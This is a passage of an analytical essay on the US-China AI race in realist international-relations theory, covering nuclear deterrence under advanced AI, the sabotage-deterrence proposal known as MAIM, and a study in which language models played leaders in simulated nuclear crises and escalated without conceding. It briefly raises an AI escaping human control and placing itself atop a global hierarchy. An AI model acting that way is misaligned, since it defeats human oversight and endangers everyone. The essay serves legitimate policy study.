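The Trump administration adopted the language of the race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*. In the opening statement, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Offensive realists would expect a great power to want this, but the plan's policies fit their theory less well than its declared aim. The plan aimed to remove regulation, build data centres and sell American AI to allies, but did not set up a crash programme to build superintelligence. It also endorsed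 open-weight models, which anyone, including Chinese companies, can download and adapt. This makes sense for a government that wants the world to depend on American technology, but it is an odd choice for one trying to make its lead as large as possible.

Maurizio Tinnirello gave an explicitly offensive-realist account of AI well before any of these, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, a chapter of the collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018). He considered AGI and superintelligence as possible routes to global hegemony and thought it very likely that states would use AI for war. He discussed that prospect alongside proposals such as Bostrom's that superintelligence should serve all humanity. He asked how international relations could manage the risks of AI better if offensive realists are right about anarchy, but he did not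 urge anyone to race.

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Book Review*, objected that the chapter could apply to any highly destructive weapon. A structural realist might welcome that, since the theory is supposed to apply to whatever weapons states have. But it is a problem for the argument for racing. States have lived with rivals' highly destructive weapons for decades, so advocates of racing have to show that AI is different. Their best arguments are that AI reaches across borders and that a lead in it grows by itself.

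### The regional limit and software

Mearsheimer's argument that great powers can dominate only their own regions rests largely on oceans, which do not slow software down. Yavuz Akdağ (2025), in *Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony*, tested whether this limit holds in cyberspace, using American policy from 2003 to 2023. He reasoned that if oceans keep great powers regional, the United States would seek global dominance in cyberspace, which has none. Defensive realism instead predicts that Washington would hold back even without physical barriers, because other states would ally against it. Akdağ compared the main official strategies with what the government did.

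Akdağ found that American cyber strategy moved from defence to offence. The Bush administration's 2003 strategy concentrated on protecting American networks. The Obama administration set up Cyber Command in 2010, and by 2015 the Defense Department was planning offensive operations while still professing restraint. The United States had already gone further with Stuxnet, a program it built with Israel to damage Iranian centrifuges, which came to light in 2010. In 2018 the Defense Department adopted a strategy of "defend forward", which meant disrupting attackers in their own networks. Vice President Pence said that year that American security would be "as dominant in the digital world as we are in the physical world", and the Biden administration largely kept this course in 2023. Akdağ concludes that the United States has sought global hegemony in cyberspace and that offensive realists should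 drop the regional limit on hegemony in that domain.

Akdağ's evidence makes it hard to argue that American aims stopped at the Western Hemisphere, but it is less persuasive about why they extended further. Cyberspace was as borderless in 2003 as in 2018, so the absence of oceans cannot explain why the strategy changed in between. Akdağ himself connects the turn to offence with growing Russian and Chinese capabilities, and defensive realists also expect states to respond to threats. He also defines expansion broadly, counting cyber diplomacy and the worldwide business of companies such as Google as signs of it. And the United States has bases and allies on several continents despite the oceans, which was Layne's original objection to the regional limit.

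Other findings in the study cast doubt on the idea that a lead in AI would bring safety. Akdağ's cyberhegemon is insecure because the country that relies most on networks also gives attackers the most targets. Its position can also change quickly. In an index compiled at Harvard's Belfer Center, Russia overtook the United Kingdom in cyber capabilities within two years. A cyberhegemon's reach also does not amount to control. Stuxnet took years to develop and cost more than $300 million, but it damaged one facility.

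Akdağ also argues that balancing fails in cyberspace because states cannot easily judge one another's capabilities and hesitate to share cyberweapons that lose their value once exposed. An ally may drag its partners into a conflict, and each new member of an alliance gives attackers more weak points to exploit. Much of this could apply to AI, but these are mostly obstacles to alliances, and Waltz also counted a state's own build-up as balancing. A rival with enough money, engineers and chips can answer an American lead by developing its own models, as China is doing.

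### How large the American lead is, and whether it would grow

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ widely. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used votes from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. By that measure, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI combined scores from many tests and measured the gap in time. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Both estimates predate many of the models in use by late 2026. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the performance of China's open-weight models as near-frontier.

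The first two figures are compatible. People voting on everyday questions may barely notice a difference between two models that matters a great deal in advanced research, so votes tend to make the gap look small. Seven months can be a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast the field is moving. Both methods compare only models that outsiders can use, so they leave out any that companies have built but not released.

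Another reason to be careful with the gap is the House Homeland Security Committee's finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which engineers train a model to imitate a better model's answers. The committee was arguing for tougher policy, so its judgement of how much Chinese companies owe to extraction deserves some caution. If that judgement is roughly right, Chinese developers might fall further behind if they lost access to American models. While they have access, however, each American advance also helps them, so faster American progress does not widen the gap much.

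The two countries are further apart in compute. According to *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (UA.News, 2026), the commission that called for a Manhattan-style programme in 2024 found in its 2026 report that the gap in available computing power remained significant, mainly because of American export restrictions. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still lagged behind Nvidia and AMD, although Chinese companies had obtained remote access to Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. Compute determines both what models a country can train and how many copies it can run. A state that could put ten times as many copies to work on research or cyber operations would have an advantage over a rival with equally good models.

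TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* states the second premise, that AI that automates AI research could give the first nation to possess it "an expanding lead" in both attack and defence. For example, suppose one state is six months ahead of its rival and the capability of its AI, on some scale, doubles every six months. Its AI is then twice as capable as its rival's. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would make its AI 2⁶, or 64, times as capable.

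But if the rival can reproduce any advance within two months, the leader is never more than two doublings ahead, or four times as capable, however early it started. The premise therefore requires both rapid self-improvement and slow imitation. Rapid self-improvement is uncertain. Adam Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on whether models keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power. The evidence on extraction suggests that imitation has been fairly quick. A state could slow it by keeping its best models secret, but it would give up much of the revenue and influence that come from selling them.

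### When racing makes sense

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, turned these uncertainties into a framework in their Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026). They ask whether progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to catch up, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. The table summarizes their advice to Washington.

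| Course of AI | Catching up | If China races for the frontier | If China does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Consider a new Manhattan Project, with strict secrecy and export controls. Mutual restraint is possible but fragile. | Protect the lead and set a pace that safety work can match. |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Race defensively, staying at the frontier while strengthening defences against AI-enabled threats. | Holding back becomes more attractive, though China might race in secret. |
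| Progress levels off | Hard | Invest steadily in research and get capable systems into wide use early. | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and spread the benefits. |
| Progress levels off | Easy | Innovate at least as fast as China and compete to spread systems abroad. | Let expected revenue guide investment and compete over adoption. |

A crash programme appears in only one of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds. The worlds need not be equally likely, so its probability is not necessarily one in eight. But if each of the three conditions had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding together would be only about 34 per cent. Advocates of racing often argue as though they had already established each condition. They could reply that a one-in-three chance of permanent subordination is enough to act on, and Sullivan and Feldman do want Washington to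 prepare for this world even if it is not the most likely. But they also want Washington to prefer policies it can reverse, and it could not reverse a national mobilisation.

The three conditions are not independent either. Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing's choice to depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how hard it would be to catch up. If the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, they think China would probably start racing overnight. A visible American crash programme might prompt China to start even earlier, so Washington could make the premise that rivals will not stop come true by acting on it.

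The original Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent on this point, because for two years its scientists were racing a competitor that had largely dropped out. American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and preparing for the worst was reasonable given what they knew in 1942. But the German army gave up hope of an early bomb that year, and Allied investigators found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944. By then the project was too far advanced for most of those involved to think of stopping, and it continued after Germany surrendered.

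Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives a different reason for speed. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that the main danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, reaching AGI faster would give states less time to misjudge one another, and AGI itself might then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade.

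Kreps adds the condition that rivals must be able to follow each other's progress through signs such as published evaluations and the scale of computing used. She wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. Her argument therefore gives little support to a Manhattan-style programme, which would depend on secrecy. She also admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival does not.

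Clarity may not calm a state that is losing, either. If AGI offered a decisive strategic advantage, a rival that knew exactly how far behind it was would have more reason to panic than one that was still guessing. The argument works best if arriving first brings no such advantage, but then there is also less reason to race. The argument also depends on timing. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and shortening it further gains little. He also thinks the pace is dangerous because it tempts companies to cut corners on safety.

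### Where defensive realists disagree

Defensive realists can accept that superintelligence would make its first owner much stronger, and even that China will not stop. They reject the final step of the argument, that a state should therefore try to reach superintelligence first, because of Glaser's warning that winning an arms race can itself be dangerous. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might, for example, threaten to sabotage the leading project. The leader's position may therefore become more dangerous as it gets closer to winning. Nuclear weapons make this worse, because a frightened loser would still have them.

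The history of the first atomic bombs gives this view some support. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb a year later with the help of stolen designs. Supporters of a race can fairly answer that atomic bombs do not design better bombs. If AI improved itself quickly, a four-year monopoly might be long enough. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a lead compounds faster than rivals can copy it, and the present evidence on copying favours the defensive side.

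Buchanan's proposal is harder for defensive realists to dismiss. A modest lead that the leader uses to work on safety is close to what Waltz thought a sensible state should want. But to Beijing, an American programme to build a lead for safety would look much like one to build a lead for dominance. The United States could show the difference by stating in advance at what point it would slow down and letting China check that it had done so. Glaser thought this sort of evidence could reassure a rival.

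Offensive realism predicts that the leader would never reach the second stage of Buchanan's plan. Suppose the United States were nine months ahead and proposed to spend six of them on safety. It would have to trust its estimate of its lead, even though some of China's work would be secret, and believe that the remaining three months were enough to protect it. On Mearsheimer's account, no government can know how much of a lead is enough, so any government in this position would find a reason to keep all nine months and try for more.

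## Whether AI could make nuclear superiority usable

A country that led its rivals in AI by nine months, or even nine years, would still face their nuclear weapons. Its lead would give it a decisive strategic advantage only if it could attack or coerce those rivals without suffering nuclear retaliation.

Many scholars doubt that any state could gain a usable nuclear advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power. They hold the nuclear revolution thesis, which says that superiority in arms is useless for conquest or coercion between nuclear powers with secure second-strike forces, meaning forces that can retaliate after absorbing a first strike. If the thesis still holds with advanced AI, the United States and China have less reason to fear each other's relative gains than Mearsheimer's reasoning suggests.

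### What nuclear weapons changed

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the cities behind it. Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that nuclear weapons removed this step, so the loser of a battle can still devastate the winner. Waltz concluded in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a state that can be sure of destroying a few of an attacker's cities has little need to match the attacker's arsenal. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis added that when neither side can win a total war, warhead counts are a poor guide to who will prevail in a crisis. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) likewise gives deterrence a central role in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

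James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues applies the thesis to AI, with North Korea as its main example. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it make the Kim regime give up its own. Fearon compares contests between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares contests between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

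Relative gains matter less in such a world because a rival cannot turn a larger economy or a better army into conquest. Powell's model gives the same result when a state would lose more by fighting than it could gain. Relative gains still matter to some extent, because Fearon expects that AI could help a state seize marginal territory for which neither side would risk its cities. He thinks better targeting might favour a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but he guesses that AI would favour defenders elsewhere, since attackers have to cross open ground under fire.

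The thesis suits defensive realism because it gives a state a point at which it can stop arming. It also implies that Mearsheimer's exception would apply only if a state no longer had to fear retaliation. He thought a state with clear nuclear superiority, meaning one that could devastate its rivals without that fear, might dominate the world.

### The earlier challenge from accuracy and sensors

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged the thesis long before the current interest in AI. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. States protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) made the general case that accurate missiles can destroy hardened weapons and better sensors can find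 hidden ones.

Small improvements in accuracy can greatly increase a warhead's chance of destroying a silo. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 200 metres, and has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If engineers halve the typical miss distance, that chance rises to about 94 per cent, on the usual assumption about how misses scatter. Sensors have also improved, with more satellites, drones and undersea listening devices collecting more kinds of signal for longer.

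Lieber and Press concluded that states have to keep working to ensure their nuclear arsenals could survive a first strike, which would explain why nuclear powers never stopped competing. China has since built hundreds of new missile silos, which fits Lieber and Press's claim that its older force was vulnerable and shows how a state can respond to that vulnerability.

### How close to perfect a first strike would have to be

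An attacker has to worry about the weapons it misses. Suppose that a state has 100 launchers, each with one warhead, and that an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. On average, five launchers will survive. The attacker's chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
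|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Small arsenals are much more exposed. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten launchers has a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. So although North Korea is a good example of what nuclear weapons have done so far, its arsenal is the kind that AI would threaten first.

Firing more warheads helps only against launchers that the attacker has found. If an attacker fires three warheads at each of 100 launchers, and each warhead independently has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, the attacker will destroy all 100 launchers about 99 per cent of the time. But if it has only a 97 per cent chance of locating each launcher, again independently, its chance of destroying them all cannot exceed about 5 per cent, however many warheads it fires. AI matters chiefly because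 it might help the attacker find the launchers.

In practice, failures would be correlated. The same software would identify every launcher, so a decoy that worked once could work a hundred times. In an extreme case, the attacker's system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails completely. Five launchers still survive on average, but the attacker now has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 and a 5 per cent chance that all 100 fire back. In a milder case, the chance of destroying each launcher is 99.5 per cent nine times in ten and 54.5 per cent the other time, which again averages 95 per cent. The attacker destroys everything about 55 per cent of the time, but one time in ten it faces about 45 surviving launchers.

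Correlation therefore makes both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely than the simple calculation implies. It also limits how confident an attacker can be. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole system has an unnoticed flaw, no number of extra warheads can raise the chance of complete success above 95 per cent. The attacker also cannot measure the chance of such a flaw, because it cannot rehearse against the real target.

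Some strategists argue that even imperfect protection against retaliation is useful. Their approach, called damage limitation, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this has long been US government policy, although most academics side with the nuclear revolution thesis. The policy fits poorly with that thesis as a description of how states behave. Jervis could call the policy irrational, but a state that keeps spending money on the ability to destroy its rival's weapons is behaving as offensive realists would expect.

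### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined how AI might weaken deterrence. Despite the title, they expect that deterrence will probably survive but be accompanied by a dangerous arms race. They discuss the ways AI might weaken it in detail in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

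To neutralise submarines, an attacker would have to track every boat on patrol and destroy them all at nearly the same moment. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors that pick up steel hulls, and satellite radar used to look for wakes. But radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Missing one boat could ruin the plan, since Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten boats, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one escaped.

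The defender can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, or keep its boats in home waters, where it can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries fearing a transparent ocean could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. The researcher Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Submarine fleets have been partly vulnerable for a time before, however. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The US Navy was often good at tracking them from the 1960s to the 1980s, but the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

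Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China rely on, look more vulnerable. Satellites and intercepts already produce more data than human analysts can review, and China parades its launchers in public, which gives developers images for training a recognition system. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard.

A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where a satellite saw it 20 minutes ago, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs about 45 warheads to cover that area, or 4,500 for a hundred launchers. If the delay between the last sighting and the explosion falls to five minutes, the attacker needs about three per launcher. Roads restrict where a truck can go, so the real figures would be lower, but the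 area still grows with the square of the delay.

The attacking missile's flight time is part of that delay, and faster analysis can't shorten it. Because the launcher can move during the flight, the attacker would need to keep watching it and redirect the warhead. The defender could respond in several ways, few of which require advanced AI. It could double its launchers' speed, which would quadruple the search area. It could also hide them in tunnels, cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or, in a crisis, shoot at satellites.

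### Missile defence

An attacker that had destroyed most of its rival's weapons would need to stop fewer missiles, so an imperfect defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. In the earlier example of a strike that destroys 95 per cent of a hundred launchers, if the attacker's defences also stop 80 per cent of the surviving warheads, each original warhead has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, and the attacker has about a 37 per cent chance of escaping retaliation entirely. If the defences stop 98 per cent, that chance rises to 90 per cent.

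Reaching such figures would be very hard. The defender has less than 30 minutes to detect missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them. AI could speed up decisions, help tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps lead to cheaper interceptors. But AI would need reliable data on an enemy's decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that the enemy could corrupt the data by staging misleading missile tests. He cites an estimate that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

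Recent technical work also suggests that the side trying to penetrate missile defences has the advantage. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) notes that the interceptors now used in space have to collide with a warhead, whereas the nuclear-tipped interceptors of the Cold War could destroy one from several kilometres away. Any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead can develop countermeasures against interceptors that rely on collision. The paper argues that weapons that enter a partial orbit, and can approach from unexpected directions, probably do not clearly improve on existing ways of defeating a defence, but that if they did, they would strengthen confidence in retaliation.

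Russia has other ways of getting past a defence. Fearon links Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, to Russian concern about missile defence and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes a missile that could fly a roundabout route to avoid radar, and reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate. Even against a perfect missile defence, states could release underwater drones near ports or smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory in advance.

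### Interference with command systems

An attacker might instead try to stop its rival's leaders from ordering retaliation. AI could help it break into communications networks, blind early-warning systems or track mobile command posts. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way AI could threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess, because both vulnerabilities and defences almost certainly exist.

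The intrusion would have to disable every working channel and remain unnoticed until the attack. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. States can disconnect critical networks from the internet, and Fearon suggests protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a rival that discovered the test might see it as the start of a nuclear war. A successful intrusion would probably disable the network only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored control.

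Some states have also arranged to retaliate if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may instruct the commander to fire. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if an attack appeared to have destroyed the leadership. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz explain in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) that such automated systems can help ensure retaliation after a strike on command networks. They also give the pessimists' reply that automation makes nuclear forces more dangerous and undermines stability. A false alarm is much worse if nobody can stop the response.

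### Fearon's defence and the problem of speed

Fearon argues that AI could make nuclear superiority usable only by making a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence possible, and he thinks both unlikely. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. Because nobody can say what such a system could do, he starts with limits that he thinks would apply even to it. It could not predict a choice that a general makes by privately flipping a coin, or forecast an event that depends on thousands of interacting parts when it lacks information about most of them. A first strike has many thousands of steps and no state can do a trial run, so Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success.

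Edward Geist of RAND goes further and, according to Fearon, thinks that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his related view that AI may make military deception more effective, acting as a "fog of war machine" that allows deterrence to hold. Winter-Levy is unsure that he would go as far as Geist on computing. His caution seems wise, since an attacker would only need a solution that worked against a particular arsenal, not a general one.

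Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposing view that a large lead in AI could end the restraint that the threat of mutual destruction has imposed on great powers since the late 1950s. A defender that lost its means of retaliation would be at the attacker's mercy within hours. The disagreement is mostly about speed, because nearly all the countermeasures Fearon relies on take time to build, and a state must first know that it needs them.

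Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improved faster than states could adapt, there would be periods of dangerous vulnerability. A rival would notice a new network of ocean sensors or a national missile shield years before it was complete. It might not notice that an intelligence agency had become much better at interpreting the satellite images it already had. The search for mobile launchers is the most worrying route because much of the improvement could happen in software and in secret.

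But the attacker would also face delays, because it would have to connect the software to its weapons, change its plans and persuade a leader to risk the country on an untried system. A large and varied arsenal, with submarines as well as land-based launchers, is therefore likely to stay secure unless one side gains a very large lead very quickly. The security of a small arsenal that relies on trucks is already less certain.

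Fearon concedes that states may have to race to preserve deterrence even where it holds. But he thinks that reaching AGI first would not bring a large enough gain in classical military advantage to justify panic or dangerous policies today. This weakens the first premise of the case for racing to superintelligence, since economic and conventional superiority would not let the leader impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival where the rival's vital interests are at stake.

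### Why a false belief in vulnerability would matter

A state acts on what it believes about its nuclear forces, so it may become dangerous if it thinks they are vulnerable, even when they are not. Suppose state B suspects that its rival is about to attack. B would lose 95 units in a war if it struck first and 100 if it waited and was attacked, so it does better by waiting unless it thinks an attack is more than 95 per cent likely. Now suppose B believes that a first strike by its rival would disarm it. If it waited and was attacked, it would then expect to lose its independence as well, for a total loss of 160 units. Striking first becomes the better choice once B thinks an attack is more than about 59 per cent likely. The rival can make the same calculation and, expecting B to strike sooner, has reason to act sooner itself.

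None of this requires B's forces to be vulnerable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis. AI makes such mistakes easier because nobody can count it as they count missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. If one side had secretly broken into the other's networks, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that beliefs about technical progress can affect how much risk states will accept when adding AI to their nuclear forces.

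Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis. The steps a frightened state takes to protect its forces can add to that fear. It may let junior commanders launch weapons, move launchers faster, or cut communications to avoid interception. Winter-Levy says all of these would increase the risk of accidents. Russia, for example, could launch its Burevestnik cruise missile early in a crisis and keep it flying so that an attack on its base would not destroy it. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* warns that an adversary might mistake the launch for preparation to attack.

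This is the security dilemma Jervis described, and it gives the leading state a reason to reassure its rival. Lalwani wants governments to be careful with claims that the first state to build advanced AI will gain a wonder weapon. A rival that believed such claims might build more warheads or prepare to fire sooner, even if the weapon never existed.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London offers a different kind of evidence. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, making 21 games. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

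On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, though they did not have to follow through, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised the player's action to a higher level of escalation than it had chosen. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines.

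GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, although Payne puts its share of the two sides' nuclear strength at 57 per cent. He calls this a "Superiority Paradox" and argues that GPT-5.2 lost because its opponents learned that it would hold back. In games with deadlines, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed it beyond the level of escalation it had chosen. No model made even a symbolic concession.

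The result resembles Fearon's auction, in which the more willing bidder can beat the better-armed one, but the rules of the game largely produced it. Whichever player escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, so the player who held back lost ground almost by definition. A player also won outright once its advantage reached five points. A nuclear attack could therefore end the game before the victim had another turn, which left retaliation, on which the nuclear revolution thesis depends, little chance to affect the outcome.

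The paradox is doubtful even within the game. The models switched sides between games, and in one open-ended game against GPT-5.2, Claude had the larger arsenal. Payne quotes Claude in that game as the "declining hegemon", the role the scenario gave to Alpha. Payne also treats GPT-5.2's losses both as a challenge to structural realism, because greater capability did not bring victory, and as confirmation of Mearsheimer's warning that rivals exploit restraint. Because the losses can be read both ways, they do little to decide between the theories.

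The games also cannot show much about governments. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics and that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios. The models had learned from human writing about strategy, and they had no population to lose. A leader deciding whether to risk real cities may behave quite differently. Testing Jervis's claim even among language models would require a game in which a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack and the damage counts against the attacker.

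## The proposal to deter an AI monopoly by threat of sabotage

A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI could build warheads, strike first in a crisis, or disable the AI project before the rival could use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on this last option in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the theory mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers with second-strike forces.

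MAIM predicts that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence will hold back because it expects its rivals to sabotage its projects. The argument for racing to superintelligence assumes that the leader could finish, but if MAIM is right, no superpower will let another do so.

### From anarchy to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from anarchy, as Waltz and Mearsheimer do. If the United States were about to build superintelligence, China could not rely on an American promise of restraint, because nothing would hold Washington to the promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same point about Russia in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. China therefore has to judge the project by what it could do to China. In this extreme case of concern for relative gains, China has reason to stop the project even if it would share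 in the medicines and economic growth that superintelligence might bring.

States also have a motive to stop the leader's AI project that is unrelated to relative gains. The leader might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, so even its allies could want the project stopped. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped human control could put itself at the top of that hierarchy.

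Sabotage is an unusual kind of balancing. In Waltz's account, states respond to a leading state by building up their own strength or joining others, whereas a saboteur reduces the leader's strength. The purpose is the same, and a state that trains cyber units for sabotage is also building up its own capabilities, as in ordinary balancing. One capable rival can carry out sabotage without allies. But every other threatened state would benefit from a successful attack without sharing the risk, so China and Russia might each hope that the other would act.

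Under the proposal, a state would follow an escalation ladder that begins with covert sabotage, moves to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres, and ends with threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja list several measures to keep this arrangement stable. Rivals would discuss which projects they would attack, let each other inspect data centres, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that it looked like a bid for dominance, which means the leader would have to remain vulnerable on purpose.

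### Seeing the threshold in time

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next. They consider it the most plausible route to a sudden, overwhelming lead and a likely way for developers to lose control.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that a foreign government could police this threshold, because AI is taking over research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. If AI did 40 per cent of a company's research one year and 50 per cent the next, a rival could not easily say when an attack became justified. Strategists call this method of advancing in small steps salami slicing. A company can also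 get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming in general will also be better at programming AI. Developers often cannot predict what their own models will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do.

The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja is that threats can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, adds that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the risk still restrains it. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

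Both examples show that a state can be vague about how it will respond. They are less helpful for cases where a state cannot see what its rival is doing, because a government would notice a failed power grid or a jet in its airspace. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that a state might hide its data centres or spread training across many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

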